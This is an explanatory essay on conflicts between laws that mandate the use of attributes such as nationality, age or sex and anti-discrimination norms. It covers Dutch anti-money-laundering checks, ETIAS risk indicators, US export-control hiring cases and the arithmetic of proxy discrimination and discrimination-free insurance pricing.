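# Laws that require decision systems to use attributes that fairness norms forbid

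## What the conflict is and the terms needed to describe it

Some laws require, or seem to require, organisations to treat people differently based on their country, age, sex, race or criminal record. Anti-discrimination law forbids the same organisations from doing this, and many people would call it unfair regardless of the law. Banks, insurers, courts and hospitals all face this conflict. Software makes it easier to see because a program applies one rule to everybody and records whom it affected.

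The following case is invented. A Dutch bank has 100,000 customers, of whom 2,000 have family roots in one country that the European Commission lists as a high risk for money laundering. The bank's software adds points to the risk score of every payment to that country. In one month it stops payments by 500 customers, 400 of whom have roots in that country. One is a nurse, born in Utrecht, who sends her mother €300 a month and must now show the bank her payslips before the payment goes through. The software has no field for ethnicity, and nobody at the bank intended to treat an ethnic group worse.

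### Who stands behind each norm

The Dutch anti-money-laundering act, the Wwft, requires banks to consider the country. De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, supervises compliance and summarised the duty in *Countering discrimination by banks in Wwft-compliance* (2024). A bank must assess every customer for money-laundering risk. If the risk is higher, for instance because money goes to a high-risk country, the bank must ask more questions and take measures such as closer monitoring. If it cannot reduce an excessive risk, it must refuse the customer or end the relationship. A bank that ignored the country altogether would break the law, so the rule is a mandate rather than a permission (a rule that allows the use of a factor without requiring it).

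The nurse's side rests on equal-treatment law. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), known as the Race Equality Directive, bans discrimination by racial or ethnic origin in fields that include services open to the public. It also requires each member state to designate an equality body that helps victims and publishes recommendations. The Dutch body is the College voor de Rechten van de Mens (Netherlands Institute for Human Rights). Its opinions do not bind a bank, but a court has to weigh them. Its assessment framework for risk profiling, *Toetsingskader risicoprofilering* (2025), expressly covers banks that screen for money laundering or sanctions.

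So the bank answers to a supervisor for the payments it lets through and to an equality body for the people it stops. DNB's follow-up report, *Discriminatie Bewust Tegengaan* (2025), states that DNB does not supervise non-discrimination, although it advises banks on it. The European legislation behind the Wwft requires banks to respect fundamental rights and the ban on discrimination when they apply the law, so on paper the two duties need not conflict, but this does little to solve the nurse's problem.

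When a bank holds a payment because of a name on a sanctions list, the hold is a nuisance and stigmatises the people involved, even if the payment soon goes through (Van Praag, 2024, *Sancties en discriminatie*). Few of them complain to the bank. More than half of the 25 banks in DNB's survey reported no discrimination complaints, while a study for the Dutch finance ministry found that people experience discrimination more often than they report it.

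### Protected attributes and proxies

A protected attribute is a trait that the law restricts as a basis for treating people differently. The list of protected attributes varies by law. Dutch equal-treatment legislation covers race, religion, gender, nationality, age, disability, marital status and part-time work. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which governs lending, covers income from public assistance in addition to the familiar grounds. The Race Equality Directive covers only racial and ethnic origin and expressly excludes nationality.

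That omission matters in cases about countries. The College explains that in law "race" is a collective term for skin colour, descent and ethnic or national origin, and that using the word implies no belief in biological races. Nationality is the legal tie between a person and a state. The European Court of Human Rights treats both as suspect grounds for different treatment, but it is stricter about race. The nurse is a Dutch citizen, so any case she has concerns ethnic origin rather than nationality.

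Her bank recorded where her money went, but not her ethnic origin. Where her money went is a proxy, a factor that is not itself protected but is correlated with a protected attribute. At the invented bank, 2% of all customers have roots in the listed country, compared with 80% of the customers the software has stopped. The College lists language skills, postcode, income and a vocational education among the well-known proxies for race or nationality. The strength of the correlation between a proxy and a protected attribute can be measured, using mathematics explained later.

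### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. DNB gives an example from when Senegal was on the high-risk list. A bank had to check payments to Senegal more closely, whoever sent them. It could not run extra checks on a customer living and working in the Netherlands merely because she held Senegalese nationality.

Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. The College looks for this disadvantage by comparing a group's chance of being checked with the average chance under random checks. If the invented bank stopped 500 customers by lottery, each customer would have a 0.5% chance of being stopped. Under the software, customers with roots in the listed country have a 20% chance, which is forty times as high.

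The classification matters because the Dutch equal-treatment act allows direct discrimination only where a statute expressly makes an exception, and no exception exists for risk profiling by race. An indirect disadvantage can still be lawful if the bank has good enough reasons. Banks have been slow to recognize indirect discrimination. Most of those in DNB's 2024 report thought of discrimination mainly as exclusion, and only a few mentioned neutral factors that point to a protected group. A year later, DNB found that 14 of 26 banks had adopted a definition covering exclusion, unequal treatment and disadvantage, but it still called weak attention to indirect discrimination the most widespread shortcoming and the hardest to fix.

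US lawyers call direct discrimination disparate treatment and indirect discrimination disparate impact. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) and in housing in 2015, but it has never decided whether the law allows them in credit. For nearly fifty years, the federal credit regulation rested on the assumption that it does, under the name "effects test". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes that regulation, removed the test in April 2026. Under its new rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a neutral criterion breaks the law only if someone designed or applied it as a proxy to favour or harm people by a protected characteristic. A lender therefore does not have to justify a criterion that unintentionally disadvantages one ethnic group under this rule.

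It is unclear whether this reading will last. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) that courts may not share it. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate impact, as Berry reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026). But the civil rights organisation National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued the CFPB on 29 October 2026, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

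States can adopt their own disparate-impact rules. New Jersey has done so, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike its rule down. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports the association's argument that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices and that federal law bars such choices. The argument has some force, because a lender that wants equal results for each group has to consider group membership, and if it then adjusts individual decisions by race, it has replaced an indirect disadvantage with direct discrimination. The argument is weaker when a lender merely drops a criterion that predicts nothing.

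### Objective justification, step by step

Objective justification can make an indirect disadvantage lawful. It requires a legitimate aim pursued by suitable, necessary and proportionate means. Under the Council's directive, a claimant first has to show facts from which a court may presume discrimination. If the court finds the nurse's figures of 20% and 0.5% enough, the bank then has to prove that there was no discrimination.

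Before applying the test, the College asks whether the law allows any justification at all. The law allows none for risk profiling that is based directly on race or runs without human involvement. If the software alone had frozen the nurse's money, the bank would lose at this step. In this example, an analyst reviews every stop, so the case continues.

The bank needs a legitimate aim. Keeping criminal money out of the payment system is one, and no one could seriously dispute that when a statute orders the bank to do it.

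Suitability is harder to establish, because the bank must show that weighing the country helps to find laundering. The College requires this proof in each case and does not accept a profile that makes no demonstrable contribution. The Dutch student finance agency, for example, spent years selecting students for checks on their housing grants before researchers found that several of its risk factors did not work. The hypothetical bank could test its software by stopping 500 payments at random and counting how many turn out to be suspicious. If random selection does as well as the software, the bank cannot defend the country factor, except to the extent that the law itself prescribes it.

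The check must also be necessary, meaning that the bank could not achieve the same aim with less harm to the people affected. The bank might accept the nurse's payslips once and let her usual €300 pass for a year. It might score the amount, the recipient and the customer's payment history together with the country. If either method catches as much laundering, stopping her payment every month is unnecessary. Where the statute prescribes the exact check, the bank has no milder option, so the necessity test applies to whatever the statute leaves the bank to decide. Some banks overlook this discretion. DNB found that some wrongly assumed that an exclusion under the Wwft can never discriminate.

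The remaining test is proportionality, which weighs all the drawbacks against the expected gain. DNB cites two Dutch rulings on postcodes that show how this test can change the outcome of a case. In 2006 the equality body banned banks from using postcodes to decide where, and on what terms, to offer mortgages. In 2014 it allowed an insurer to use the same proxy in setting premiums for death risk, partly because the premiums varied little, which made the harm smaller than in the mortgage case. The nurse's case could likewise be decided differently for a two-hour hold than for a closed account, even if the same score triggered both.

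The US effects test had a similar structure. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), describes its three questions: whether a practice had a disproportionate effect, whether a business need justified it, and whether a less discriminatory alternative would serve that need. NCLC represents the plaintiffs in the October lawsuit and is not neutral, but lenders worked with this test for decades.

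### How a group average gets into a score

A risk score starts from old cases with known outcomes. Developers look for features that were more common among the bad outcomes, give each feature a weight, and add up the weights for every new case. Suppose the invented bank's archive holds 10,000 payments to the listed country, and 50 of them (0.5%) led to a report to the authorities. For other foreign payments the figure is 0.1%, so the developers add points for payments to that country. Each percentage is a base rate, meaning how common an outcome is in a group before anything is known about the individual. The nurse has done nothing to earn the points, which come from strangers' payments to the same country. Of those payments, 199 out of every 200 led to no report. Adding more features would compare her with people who resemble her more closely, but her score would still depend on other people's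 records.

The archive is also flawed because it can contain reports only on payments that somebody examined. If analysts used to examine payments to that country five times as often, they would have found five times as many suspicious ones even if laundering were equally common everywhere. The College warns of this effect in offence statistics by ethnic group, where selective checks produce selective findings, which then seem to justify the next round of checks.

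Lenders can check their predictions more easily, because they learn whether each borrower repaid, though never whether a rejected applicant would have. The CFPB's commentary requires them to revalidate a credit scoring system periodically, for instance by comparing the share of late payers at each score level, and to adjust it when its predictions are no longer sound. Age is the only protected attribute that such a system may use as a variable, and an elderly applicant's age must not count against them. The law does not require lenders to use age.

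### Two meanings of "fairness norm"

The term "fairness norm" covers both law and moral conviction, which can differ. "Discriminate" is also ambiguous. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan et al., 2025), a study of how language models treat social groups, notes that it can mean to differentiate between groups or to do so unjustly. The study also separates fact-based questions from value-based ones. Whether the law allows a bank to take country into account is a question of fact, but whether the law should allow it is a question of value, which statutes can't answer.

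The nurse may well feel discriminated against by a check that a court would uphold. DNB calls this perceived discrimination and notes that it harms people's well-being and their trust in institutions whether or not actual discrimination has occurred. A change in the law can also create a gap between what is legal and what people think is fair. The CFPB's new rule, which took effect on 21 July 2026, gave Americans who thought unjustified unequal effects were wrong no reason to change their minds.

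Some people believe fairness requires more than the law does. One such belief has a statistical form called demographic parity, which *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), a report from Eindhoven University of Technology, defines by comparing the selection rates of different groups. Under demographic parity, the invented bank would have to stop customers of every origin at the same rate. Under objective justification, the rates may differ if the reasons are good enough. There are moral arguments for and against the view that an accurate group prediction can wrong someone even when the reasons are good.

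### Forms of settlement

Lawmakers, courts and professions have settled the conflict in six main ways:

- Exemption: anti-discrimination law does not apply to conduct that another law requires, which is how Kifid's *Uitspraak Geschillencommissie Financiële Dienstverlening nr. 2022-0346* (2022), a ruling by the Dutch financial complaints body, treats the ban on nationality discrimination.
- Narrowing: the decision-maker may count conduct linked to a group, but not membership of the group.
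- Prohibition: the decision-maker may not use the attribute at all, even if it predicts accurately.
- Split by function: the law allows the attribute for one purpose, such as calculating an insurer's reserves, and bans it for another, such as setting prices.
- Replacement: a measure or formula that does not use the attribute takes the place of one that did.
- Use with warnings: the attribute stays in the calculation, and whoever relies on the result receives a notice of its limits.

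## What the law requires, what it permits and what firms wrongly think it requires

A bank, a court or an employer needs one of these settlements only if the law obliges it to use the attribute, and often the law does not. A rule is a mandate if a system with no access to the attribute would make decisions that break the law. Otherwise, the organisation has chosen to use the attribute and must defend that choice on other grounds.

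The law can require a firm to use an attribute in one decision but not in another. A US defence company must check an engineer's citizenship or immigration status before it lets her open certain technical drawings, but export law does not require it to consider her citizenship when it ranks applicants for her job. Several companies treated hiring and access as a single decision, and some of them paid penalties for it.

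US employment law already uses a version of this test. The Immigration and Nationality Act generally forbids employers from selecting workers by immigration status or citizenship, with an exception for restrictions "required by a law, regulation, government contract, or executive order" (Justice Department fact sheet, *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws*, 2024). An employer does not qualify for the exception merely because it thinks a restriction is prudent.

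### Four kinds of rule

The test gives a different answer for each of four kinds of rule.

| What the law does | Example | Does ignoring the attribute break the law? |
|---|---|---|
| Names the attribute and fixes its effect | The EU's cap on bank deposits by Russian nationals | Yes |
| Names a factor but leaves its weight open | The country of a payment in money-laundering checks | Yes, but the law does not state how much weight is enough |
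| Demands an accurate assessment | The right to a sentence based on accurate information, at issue in the Wisconsin case *Loomis*, where a reoffending score counted sex | Only if no assessment without the attribute is accurate enough |
| Permits the attribute | The EU's former exception for sex in insurance premiums | No |

When the law requires accuracy, only evidence can show whether an attribute is necessary. A US lender that drops age from its credit score and still predicts late payments well enough has met its duty to keep the score sound. Anyone who claims to need an attribute for accuracy should therefore be able to show how much worse the predictions get without it. Whether the attribute is necessary may change when better data become available.

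The same body of law can restrict the use of an attribute and still permit it in some cases. The law firm Covington notes that the Immigration and Nationality Act (INA) rules limit selection by citizenship but let an employer prefer a US citizen to an equally qualified foreigner. Employers are not required to use this preference.

### ETIAS: fixed effects and open weights

ETIAS, the European Travel Information and Authorisation System, is a planned travel permit for people who can visit most of Europe without a visa. Some rules in its legal basis, *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), fix the effect of an attribute, while others let officials decide how much weight to give one.

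Article 1 of the European Union's regulation uses nationality to determine who has to apply for a permit. It covers nationals of non-EU countries who need no visa. *Pre-travel Screening of Visa-exempt Visitors for Security and Migration Risks*, by eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs the bloc's border databases, puts the number of such countries at almost 60. The permit costs €20, but applicants under 18 or over 70 get it free. Software therefore has to use nationality to identify who needs a permit, and age to avoid charging a ten-year-old €20. Because the law mandates both rules, the programmers had no choice, and anyone who finds the rules unfair has to take it up with the legislature.

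The risk screening leaves much more open. Article 33, in the version in force at the end of 2020, prescribes an algorithm that compares each application with "specific risk indicators" for security, illegal immigration and epidemics. Officials arrive at the indicators in three steps:

1. The European Commission defines the risks from statistics and other evidence. It looks, for instance, for groups of travellers who overstay unusually often or whom border guards unusually often turn away.
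2. The Commission then specifies the risks in a second legal act and reviews them at least every six months.
3. The ETIAS Central Unit, a team at the EU border agency Frontex, translates the risks into indicators. It must consult a screening board, assess each indicator before use and evaluate it afterwards.

The European Commission describes the analysis as a search for sets of characteristics that identify groups of travellers associated with a risk. An indicator combines data that must include "one or several" of the following: age range, sex, nationality, country and city of residence, level of education, and job group. A hypothetical indicator could cover men under 30 without secondary education who live in one city.

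Because the regulation calls for "one or several" of the listed items, a screening algorithm that used none of them would break it. An algorithm that used only city of residence and job group would comply, even though it ignored sex, age and nationality. On this wording, the regulation requires the use of at least one item from the list but only permits the use of any particular protected attribute. In practice the Central Unit may find nationality hard to leave out. If the statistics showed one nationality overstaying at five times the usual rate, officials who ignored it would have to explain why.

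Article 33 also limits the indicators, which must be targeted and proportionate. They may never be based on sex alone or age alone, though the article sets no such limit for nationality. They may not be based at all on information that reveals race, colour, ethnic or social origin, language, genetic features, disability, sexual orientation, birth or property. The same ban covers information that reveals religious or philosophical beliefs, political or other opinions, or membership of a trade union or a national minority.

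The permitted list includes nationality, from which officials can often infer language, a forbidden ground. A Japanese passport, for example, is good evidence of a traveller's first language. Since the legislature expressly allowed nationality, it can hardly have meant to ban everything from which officials could infer a forbidden trait. The article does not specify where the boundary lies.

Risk indicators can influence the statistics that seem to confirm them, as in the archive of the invented Dutch bank. The law allows indicators to draw on ETIAS's own refusal rates for groups of travellers, and the rate will probably rise for any group that an indicator singles out for a closer look. Overstaying figures from the Entry/Exit System, the EU's new border register, should be less exposed to this risk, because the register includes travellers whom nobody suspected. The EU's data protection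 supervisor asked for indicators that wrongly identify as few innocent people as possible (EDPS, 2021). Indicators must be evaluated after use, which gives officials a chance to count those people.

There is nothing to count yet because ETIAS is not running, and eu-LISA states that nobody can apply. The official website had announced a start in the last quarter of 2026, but the EU removed that date in the summer, according to The Connexion's *Delay forecast for EU travel authorisation scheme after website changes* (2026), which links the delay to difficulties with the Entry/Exit System. Which?'s *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos* quotes the Commission as promising a date "once all conditions are in place". Rowland's *ETIAS* (2026) reported that on 17 October 2026 there was still no date and that a launch before the end of the year had become unlikely.

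### US export controls: what the rules require

Employers in the American defence and aerospace industries are the clearest example of over-compliance, the use of an attribute beyond what the law requires. Two sets of regulations restrict who may see sensitive technology. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover defence goods, services and technical data. The Commerce Department administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover commercial goods, software and technology, including items with possible military uses. Both apply inside the United States, so an employer that shows a controlled drawing to a foreign employee in Ohio has made a "deemed export" to that employee's country.

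Any "US person" may see controlled material at a US company without government approval. The term covers more people than many employers thought. It includes US citizens, US nationals, lawful permanent residents (green-card holders), refugees and people with asylum.

Suppose a drone maker in Ohio needs an engineer to work with ITAR drawings. Its three good applicants are a US citizen, a refugee from Eritrea and an Indian engineer with an H-1B work visa. The citizen and the refugee are both US persons, so they can do the work without a licence. The company generally needs a State Department licence before the Indian engineer can start. Covington points out that the export rules take part of their definition of a US person from the INA's list of protected workers. The people who can do this work without a licence are therefore largely the same people the INA protects against citizenship discrimination,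 so there is much less room for conflict between the two laws than employers assumed.

Export controls do require firms to consider the nationality of foreign persons. Vedder Price's *Navigating Export Compliance and Anti-Discrimination* (2019) explains that the State Department treats a release of technical data to a foreign person as an export to every country where that person has ever held citizenship or permanent residency, while the Commerce Department looks only at the most recent one. A Canadian who used to be an Iranian citizen would count as both Iranian and Canadian under the State Department's rules but only as Canadian under the Commerce Department's. The law firm Pillsbury adds that Energy Department rules bar citizens of some countries from working in facilities that house controlled nuclear material unless the company has a licence. A firm whose software opened controlled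 files to employees without regard to nationality would break the law.

The ITAR and the EAR contain no employment or hiring requirements, as the Justice Department stresses in its fact sheet. They restrict access to controlled material, and an employer can comply by obtaining a licence.

### How employers went too far

The business jet maker Honda Aircraft published at least 25 job postings between August 2015 and December 2016 that accepted only US citizens or, in some cases, only citizens and green-card holders. The Justice Department concluded that the company had misunderstood the export rules, and Honda Aircraft paid $44,626 in a 2019 settlement. The rocket engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne allegedly reserved 12 mechanic jobs for citizens and paid $37,008 in 2021, according to Covington. The Justice Department reported that the case began when a green-card holder complained that the company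 had not considered him for one of those jobs.

Other employers made the smaller mistake of accepting green-card holders but not refugees or people with asylum. Aero Precision, a firearm manufacturer in Washington state, screened out both groups for about five months in 2020. Its settlement with the Justice Department required training and monitoring.

General Motors paid far more, $365,000, although it had not reserved jobs for citizens. In April 2023 the Justice Department announced that the company had demanded too many documents from workers who were not citizens. Until at least September 2021, GM required green-card holders to show an unexpired foreign passport as a condition of employment. Green-card holders are US persons, so their other nationality had no bearing on whether they could see controlled material. For almost two years GM had also merged its export check with Form I-9,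 which every US employer uses to record that a new worker may work in the country. Workers may choose which of the accepted documents to show for that form, but GM took that choice away from newly hired non-citizens. The department published the first version of its fact sheet on the day of the announcement and revised it in March 2024.

The biggest dispute, which ended without an answer, began in August 2023, when the Justice Department sued SpaceX. The suit alleged that from at least September 2018 to May 2022 the company had discouraged and rejected refugees and people with asylum, and that it had publicly blamed export law for this. The jobs included cooks, baristas and dishwashers as well as rocket engineers. Michigan Public's *The Justice Department is suing SpaceX for allegedly not hiring refugees* (2023) quotes SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, calling the suit a "weaponization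 of the DOJ for political purposes". Fortune's *Justice Department sues SpaceX claiming it discouraged refugees and asylum seekers* (2023) reports the company's position that it needed talent too much to limit its pool by discriminating against anyone.

A federal court in Texas halted the case because SpaceX had challenged the constitutionality of the administrative judges assigned to hear it. Under the new administration, the department asked to drop the complaint, and a judge dismissed it on 24 February 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOJ drops case against SpaceX for discriminatory hiring practices against immigrants*. The dismissal was "with prejudice", so the department cannot bring the same claim again. No judge decided whether SpaceX had discriminated. In these cases, the government's reading of the law therefore rests on its own guidance and on settlements,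 which companies may sign just to avoid a trial. However, the export rules define who counts as a US person clearly enough to leave little room for dispute.

### A procedure that complies with both laws

The fact sheet and the advice from Covington combine into a procedure that the drone maker could follow:

1. Before it advertises, the company lists the jobs that involve controlled material. For all other jobs it asks nothing about citizenship. Honda Aircraft had to accept this rule in its settlement with the Justice Department.
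2. The advertisement mentions export controls but sets no citizenship requirement. If the company is unwilling to apply for licences, it states this in the advertisement.
3. The company chooses the best applicant and makes an offer that depends on the export check. The law does not require it to wait until this point, but waiting lowers the legal risk.
4. The candidate fills in a separate form about citizenship and immigration status, which explains why the company is asking. A compliance officer outside the personnel department reads the form and reports only whether the candidate needs a licence.
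5. A US person can start work. For anyone else the company looks for a licence exception, applies for a licence, or withdraws the offer under the policy it announced. If it withdraws, it must base the decision on the licence and not on citizenship.
6. The company completes Form I-9 separately, lets the worker choose the documents, and files the papers apart from the export check.

The refugee gets through this procedure without delay, but the Indian engineer may not. Pillsbury estimates that a licence can take four to six months or even a year, and the government will almost certainly refuse one for some nationalities and technologies.

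Lawyers are less sure how far an employer may go in rejecting applicants who would need an export licence. Covington thinks a company may decide in advance never to seek licences and then reject everyone who would need one. According to Pillsbury, the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division is stricter and holds that an employer may not substitute its judgment for the government's and reject someone because of national origin, even if the job requires a licence. Pillsbury suggests requiring successful candidates to be legally authorised to do the work by a certain date, which it considers neutral. But when that authorisation is an export licence, only foreign applicants can lack it, so the condition works as a proxy for citizenship and is hard to defend unless the company really needs someone by that date.

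### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The Civil Rights Division changed its priorities in 2025. Its head, Harmeet Dhillon, called protecting American workers from employers who favour foreign visa holders "a top priority" (Justice Department, July 2025). The division still relies on the INA's ban on selecting workers by citizenship status, but now mostly enforces it against employers who favour visa holders rather than those who favour citizens. In April 2026 the Justice Department announced that the staffing company Compunnel had agreed to pay $255,420 in penalties and $58,000 in back pay over advertisements that favoured visa holders and in some cases excluded citizens and green-card holders.

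Elegant Enterprise-Wide Solutions, an IT company in Virginia, settled with the Justice Department after posting job advertisements that an AI tool had written. Some of them accepted only applicants with certain visas, a restriction that no law authorised, according to the department's *Civil Rights Division Obtains Settlement with a Company that Used AI-Generated Advertisements* (2026). The department held the company responsible "no matter who — or what — drafts a job advertisement". The agreement, dated 23 February 2026, gave the company 60 days to revise its employment policies (Virginia Lawyers Weekly, 2026).

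The export-control guidance is still in use. The Justice Department's *IER Letters of Resolutions FY 2026* lists cases that its Immigrant and Employee Rights Section closed by letter. In January 2026 a staffing company in Florida promised to train its staff with the fact sheet. In March a manufacturing and distribution company in Miami promised to correct its incomplete description of US persons. Neither summary mentions a fine. The department reserves such letters for employers that settle with the complainant or correct their practices voluntarily, so these cases don't establish that it now tolerates this kind of over-compliance. Still, an employer comparing the two letters with what Compunnel paid could easily decide that Compunnel's mistake is the one to worry about.

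### When only leniency is expensive

That calculation leads to an objection to the whole distinction between mandates and permissions. If a supervisor punishes every lapse heavily but barely punishes excessive caution, a sensible firm will treat each permission as a duty, and the people the firm turns away will care little that the law never required this.

Suppose the drone maker expects a $1 million fine if it shows a drawing to the wrong person, and a $40,000 penalty, a little less than Honda Aircraft paid, if it wrongly rejects an applicant. It estimates a 5% chance of an export violation if it hires the Indian engineer, because licence conditions are complicated, and a 10% chance of a discrimination penalty if it rejects him. The $1 million and both probabilities are invented. The expected fines are $50,000 for hiring him and $4,000 for rejecting him. Even with a penalty as large as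 GM's, the expected cost of rejecting him would be only $36,500, so the company will reject him if it considers only fines.

The refugee, by contrast, needs no licence, so the company cannot violate the export rules by showing her the drawings. Rejecting her saves nothing and has an expected cost of $4,000. But if the company sees even a 0.5% chance that it has misread her papers and is wrong about her status, hiring her has an expected cost of $5,000, and rejection looks cheaper again. Employers do make mistakes with such papers. In a case that the Justice Department closed in May 2026, a property management company had refused an employee's asylum document when it rechecked his permission to work. It later admitted the error, offered him his job back and paid him $30,000.

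The objection explains quite well why firms over-comply, but it does not give them a legal defence. Kristen Clarke, then head of the Civil Rights Division, said when the GM settlement came out that export control laws neither justify nor authorise discrimination against non-citizens. The remedies also differ, because only a legislature can remove a mandate, while a clearer explanation of the law can end over-compliance. If the fact sheet lowers the drone maker's doubt about the refugee from 0.5% to 0.1%, the expected cost of hiring her falls to $1,000 and the company no longer has a financial reason to reject her. A higher discrimination penalty would also remove that reason.

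The objection is stronger where the law names a factor but does not say how much weight to give it. No list of documents can help there. A Dutch bank can prove that it considered the country of a payment, but not that it gave the country enough weight, and the central bank that judges this does not supervise discrimination. The ETIAS Central Unit will face similar pressure once the system starts. A visitor who overstays after the indicators failed to flag him will appear in the next round of statistics, but an honest traveller who abandons her trip because her application took too long probably will not.

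## How proxies carry a protected trait, and how to measure it

The simplest way to comply with a law that forbids using a protected attribute is to delete it from the data. This rarely removes the attribute's influence, because its proxies remain. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank that trains software on twenty years of loan data that omits skin colour but includes postcodes, which correlate with racial origin. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) describes a lending algorithm that rejects people who attended a particular high school and a promotion algorithm that penalises employees for taking paternity leave.

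A regulator has to measure how much a protected trait influences decisions, including through proxies, to know whether a ban works or whether a bank gives a country more weight than the law requires.

### Three kinds of proxy

A factor that correlates with a protected attribute may predict an outcome because it reveals the attribute, because it carries other relevant information, or both. In an invented example, a car insurer has equal numbers of high-mileage and low-mileage drivers. Men make up 80% of the high-mileage drivers and 20% of the low-mileage drivers, so half of all the drivers are men. Mileage is a proxy for sex here because guessing "man" for high mileage and "woman" for low mileage is right 80% of the time.

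The effect on prices depends on how much men and women cost the insurer. The table gives three possibilities, with expected annual claims in euros.

| What mileage does | High mileage: men / women | Low mileage: men / women | Price gap with sex deleted | Gap due to mileage itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts for its own reasons | 500 / 500 | 300 / 300 | 200 | 200 |
| Only reveals sex | 500 / 300 | 500 / 300 | 120 | 0 |
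| Does both | 600 / 400 | 400 / 200 | 320 | 200 |

If men and women with the same mileage cost the insurer the same, the correlation between mileage and sex does not distort the price. If mileage predicts cost only through its correlation with sex, high-mileage drivers pay €120 more because more of them are men.

*Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) gives two real examples of proxies. Where only members of one ethnic group speak a certain language, a policyholder's native language is little more than a proxy for ethnicity. Diabetes raises health costs itself, but it also carries information about ethnicity because some ethnic groups are more prone to it.

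Definitions of a proxy differ on these cases. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) cites one from the US Federal Reserve that covers only factors whose predictive power comes entirely from their link to the group. That definition is too narrow to include diabetes, however much of its effect on the price comes from ethnicity. A test of correlation alone is too broad, because it counts mileage as a proxy even where mileage does no harm. Many lenders nonetheless sort their variables into green, yellow and red lists, and reviewers look for those that correlate highly with a forbidden ground. Such lists can also miss a "complex" proxy, a set of factors that reveals the group only in combination.

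### Why deletion shifts the effect

Suppose mileage does both, and the insurer deletes sex because the law bans it from premiums, as EU law does. The model now sees only the average cost of each mileage group:

- High mileage: 0.8 × 600 + 0.2 × 400 = 560
- Low mileage: 0.2 × 400 + 0.8 × 200 = 240

The model minimises its prediction errors, and the best single prediction for high-mileage drivers reflects that most of them are men, even though nobody instructed the model to use sex as a factor. Economists call this omitted-variable bias. When a model omits a relevant factor, the factors that correlate with it absorb its effect. High mileage adds €200 to a driver's cost for both men and women, but the model charges €320 for it.

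A high-mileage woman and a low-mileage man both have expected claims of €400. With sex deleted, she pays €560 and he pays €240.

Deletion can also hide a real effect. If men made up 20% of high-mileage drivers and 80% of low-mileage drivers, the prices would be €440 and €360. High mileage would still add €200 to anyone's cost, but high-mileage drivers would pay only €80 more, because men's higher claims would raise the low-mileage price more than the high-mileage price.

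### The discrimination-free price

Lindholm and colleagues propose a correction that keeps mileage in the price but stops it from standing in for sex. The insurer first estimates expected claims from all the data, including sex. For each mileage group it then averages the estimates for men and women, using their shares among all drivers instead of their shares in that group. In symbols:

- Price with sex deleted: μ(x) = Σ μ(x, d) × P(d | x)
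- Discrimination-free price: h(x) = Σ μ(x, d) × P(d)

Here μ(x, d) is the expected cost of a driver with mileage x and sex d, and the sum runs over both sexes. P(d | x) is the share of each sex among drivers with that mileage, and P(d) is its share among all drivers. Since half of all drivers are men, the corrected prices are:

- High mileage: 0.5 × 600 + 0.5 × 400 = 500
- Low mileage: 0.5 × 400 + 0.5 × 200 = 300

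The gap falls from €320 to €200, so €120 of it came from mileage acting as a proxy for sex. Pope and Sydnor had already proposed essentially the same method in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (2011). They recommended it over banning contentious variables because it preserves more accuracy.

In the example, the typical difference between a driver's price and expected claims (the root mean square) is €80 with sex deleted and €100 with the corrected price. If the insurer also drops mileage and charges everyone €400, the difference rises to about €179. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* quotes the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst, who warn that protecting groups from systematic disadvantage means reducing "the overall accuracy of all determinations". The correction does reduce accuracy here, but far less than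 removing the proxy, mileage.

### What the correction requires

The insurer has to know its customers' sex to remove the effect of sex from the price. Lindholm and colleagues call this an important conclusion of their work, which is awkward for privacy law. The invented Dutch bank from earlier could not calculate a corrected risk score because its software has no field for ethnicity.

The insurer also needs cost estimates for every combination of factors, and some combinations do not exist. If a factor is a degree from a girls' college, the insurer has no data from which to estimate what a man with that degree would cost. A bank would have a milder version of this problem if hardly anyone without family roots in a country sent money there.

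The corrected prices may also fail to cover the claims. They cover them in the mileage example, where being a man adds the same €200 at either mileage, but Lindholm and colleagues give a health insurance example in which they fall short. Women make up 85% of the smokers and 30% of the non-smokers, and women claim more often. The correction lowers the expected number of claims per smoker from 0.229 to 0.200, but it predicts 110.77 claims across the portfolio when there were 112. The insurer can close the gap by giving women a weight of 48.3% instead of their actual share of 44.8%.

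Competition is harder to deal with. High-mileage drivers cost €560 on average, so an insurer that charges them €500 loses €60 on each. Its low-mileage customers, who pay €300, would leave for a rival that had only removed sex from its pricing model and charged €240. Lindholm and colleagues mention this problem, known as adverse selection, but do not try to solve it. A regulator could remove this particular incentive by requiring every insurer to apply the correction.

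The correction is not a remedy for past injustice either. It protects whichever group the proxy disadvantages, which in the mileage example is men. The law also defines indirect discrimination more narrowly than the paper does, because a court looks for a disadvantage to a protected group, not just a model that could infer membership. Lindholm and colleagues accept that their adjustment may be legally unnecessary where no such disadvantage exists.

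### Corrected prices can still differ between groups

Under the corrected prices, men still pay more on average than women (€460 versus €340) because more men drive long distances. Anyone who defines fairness as demographic parity will object.

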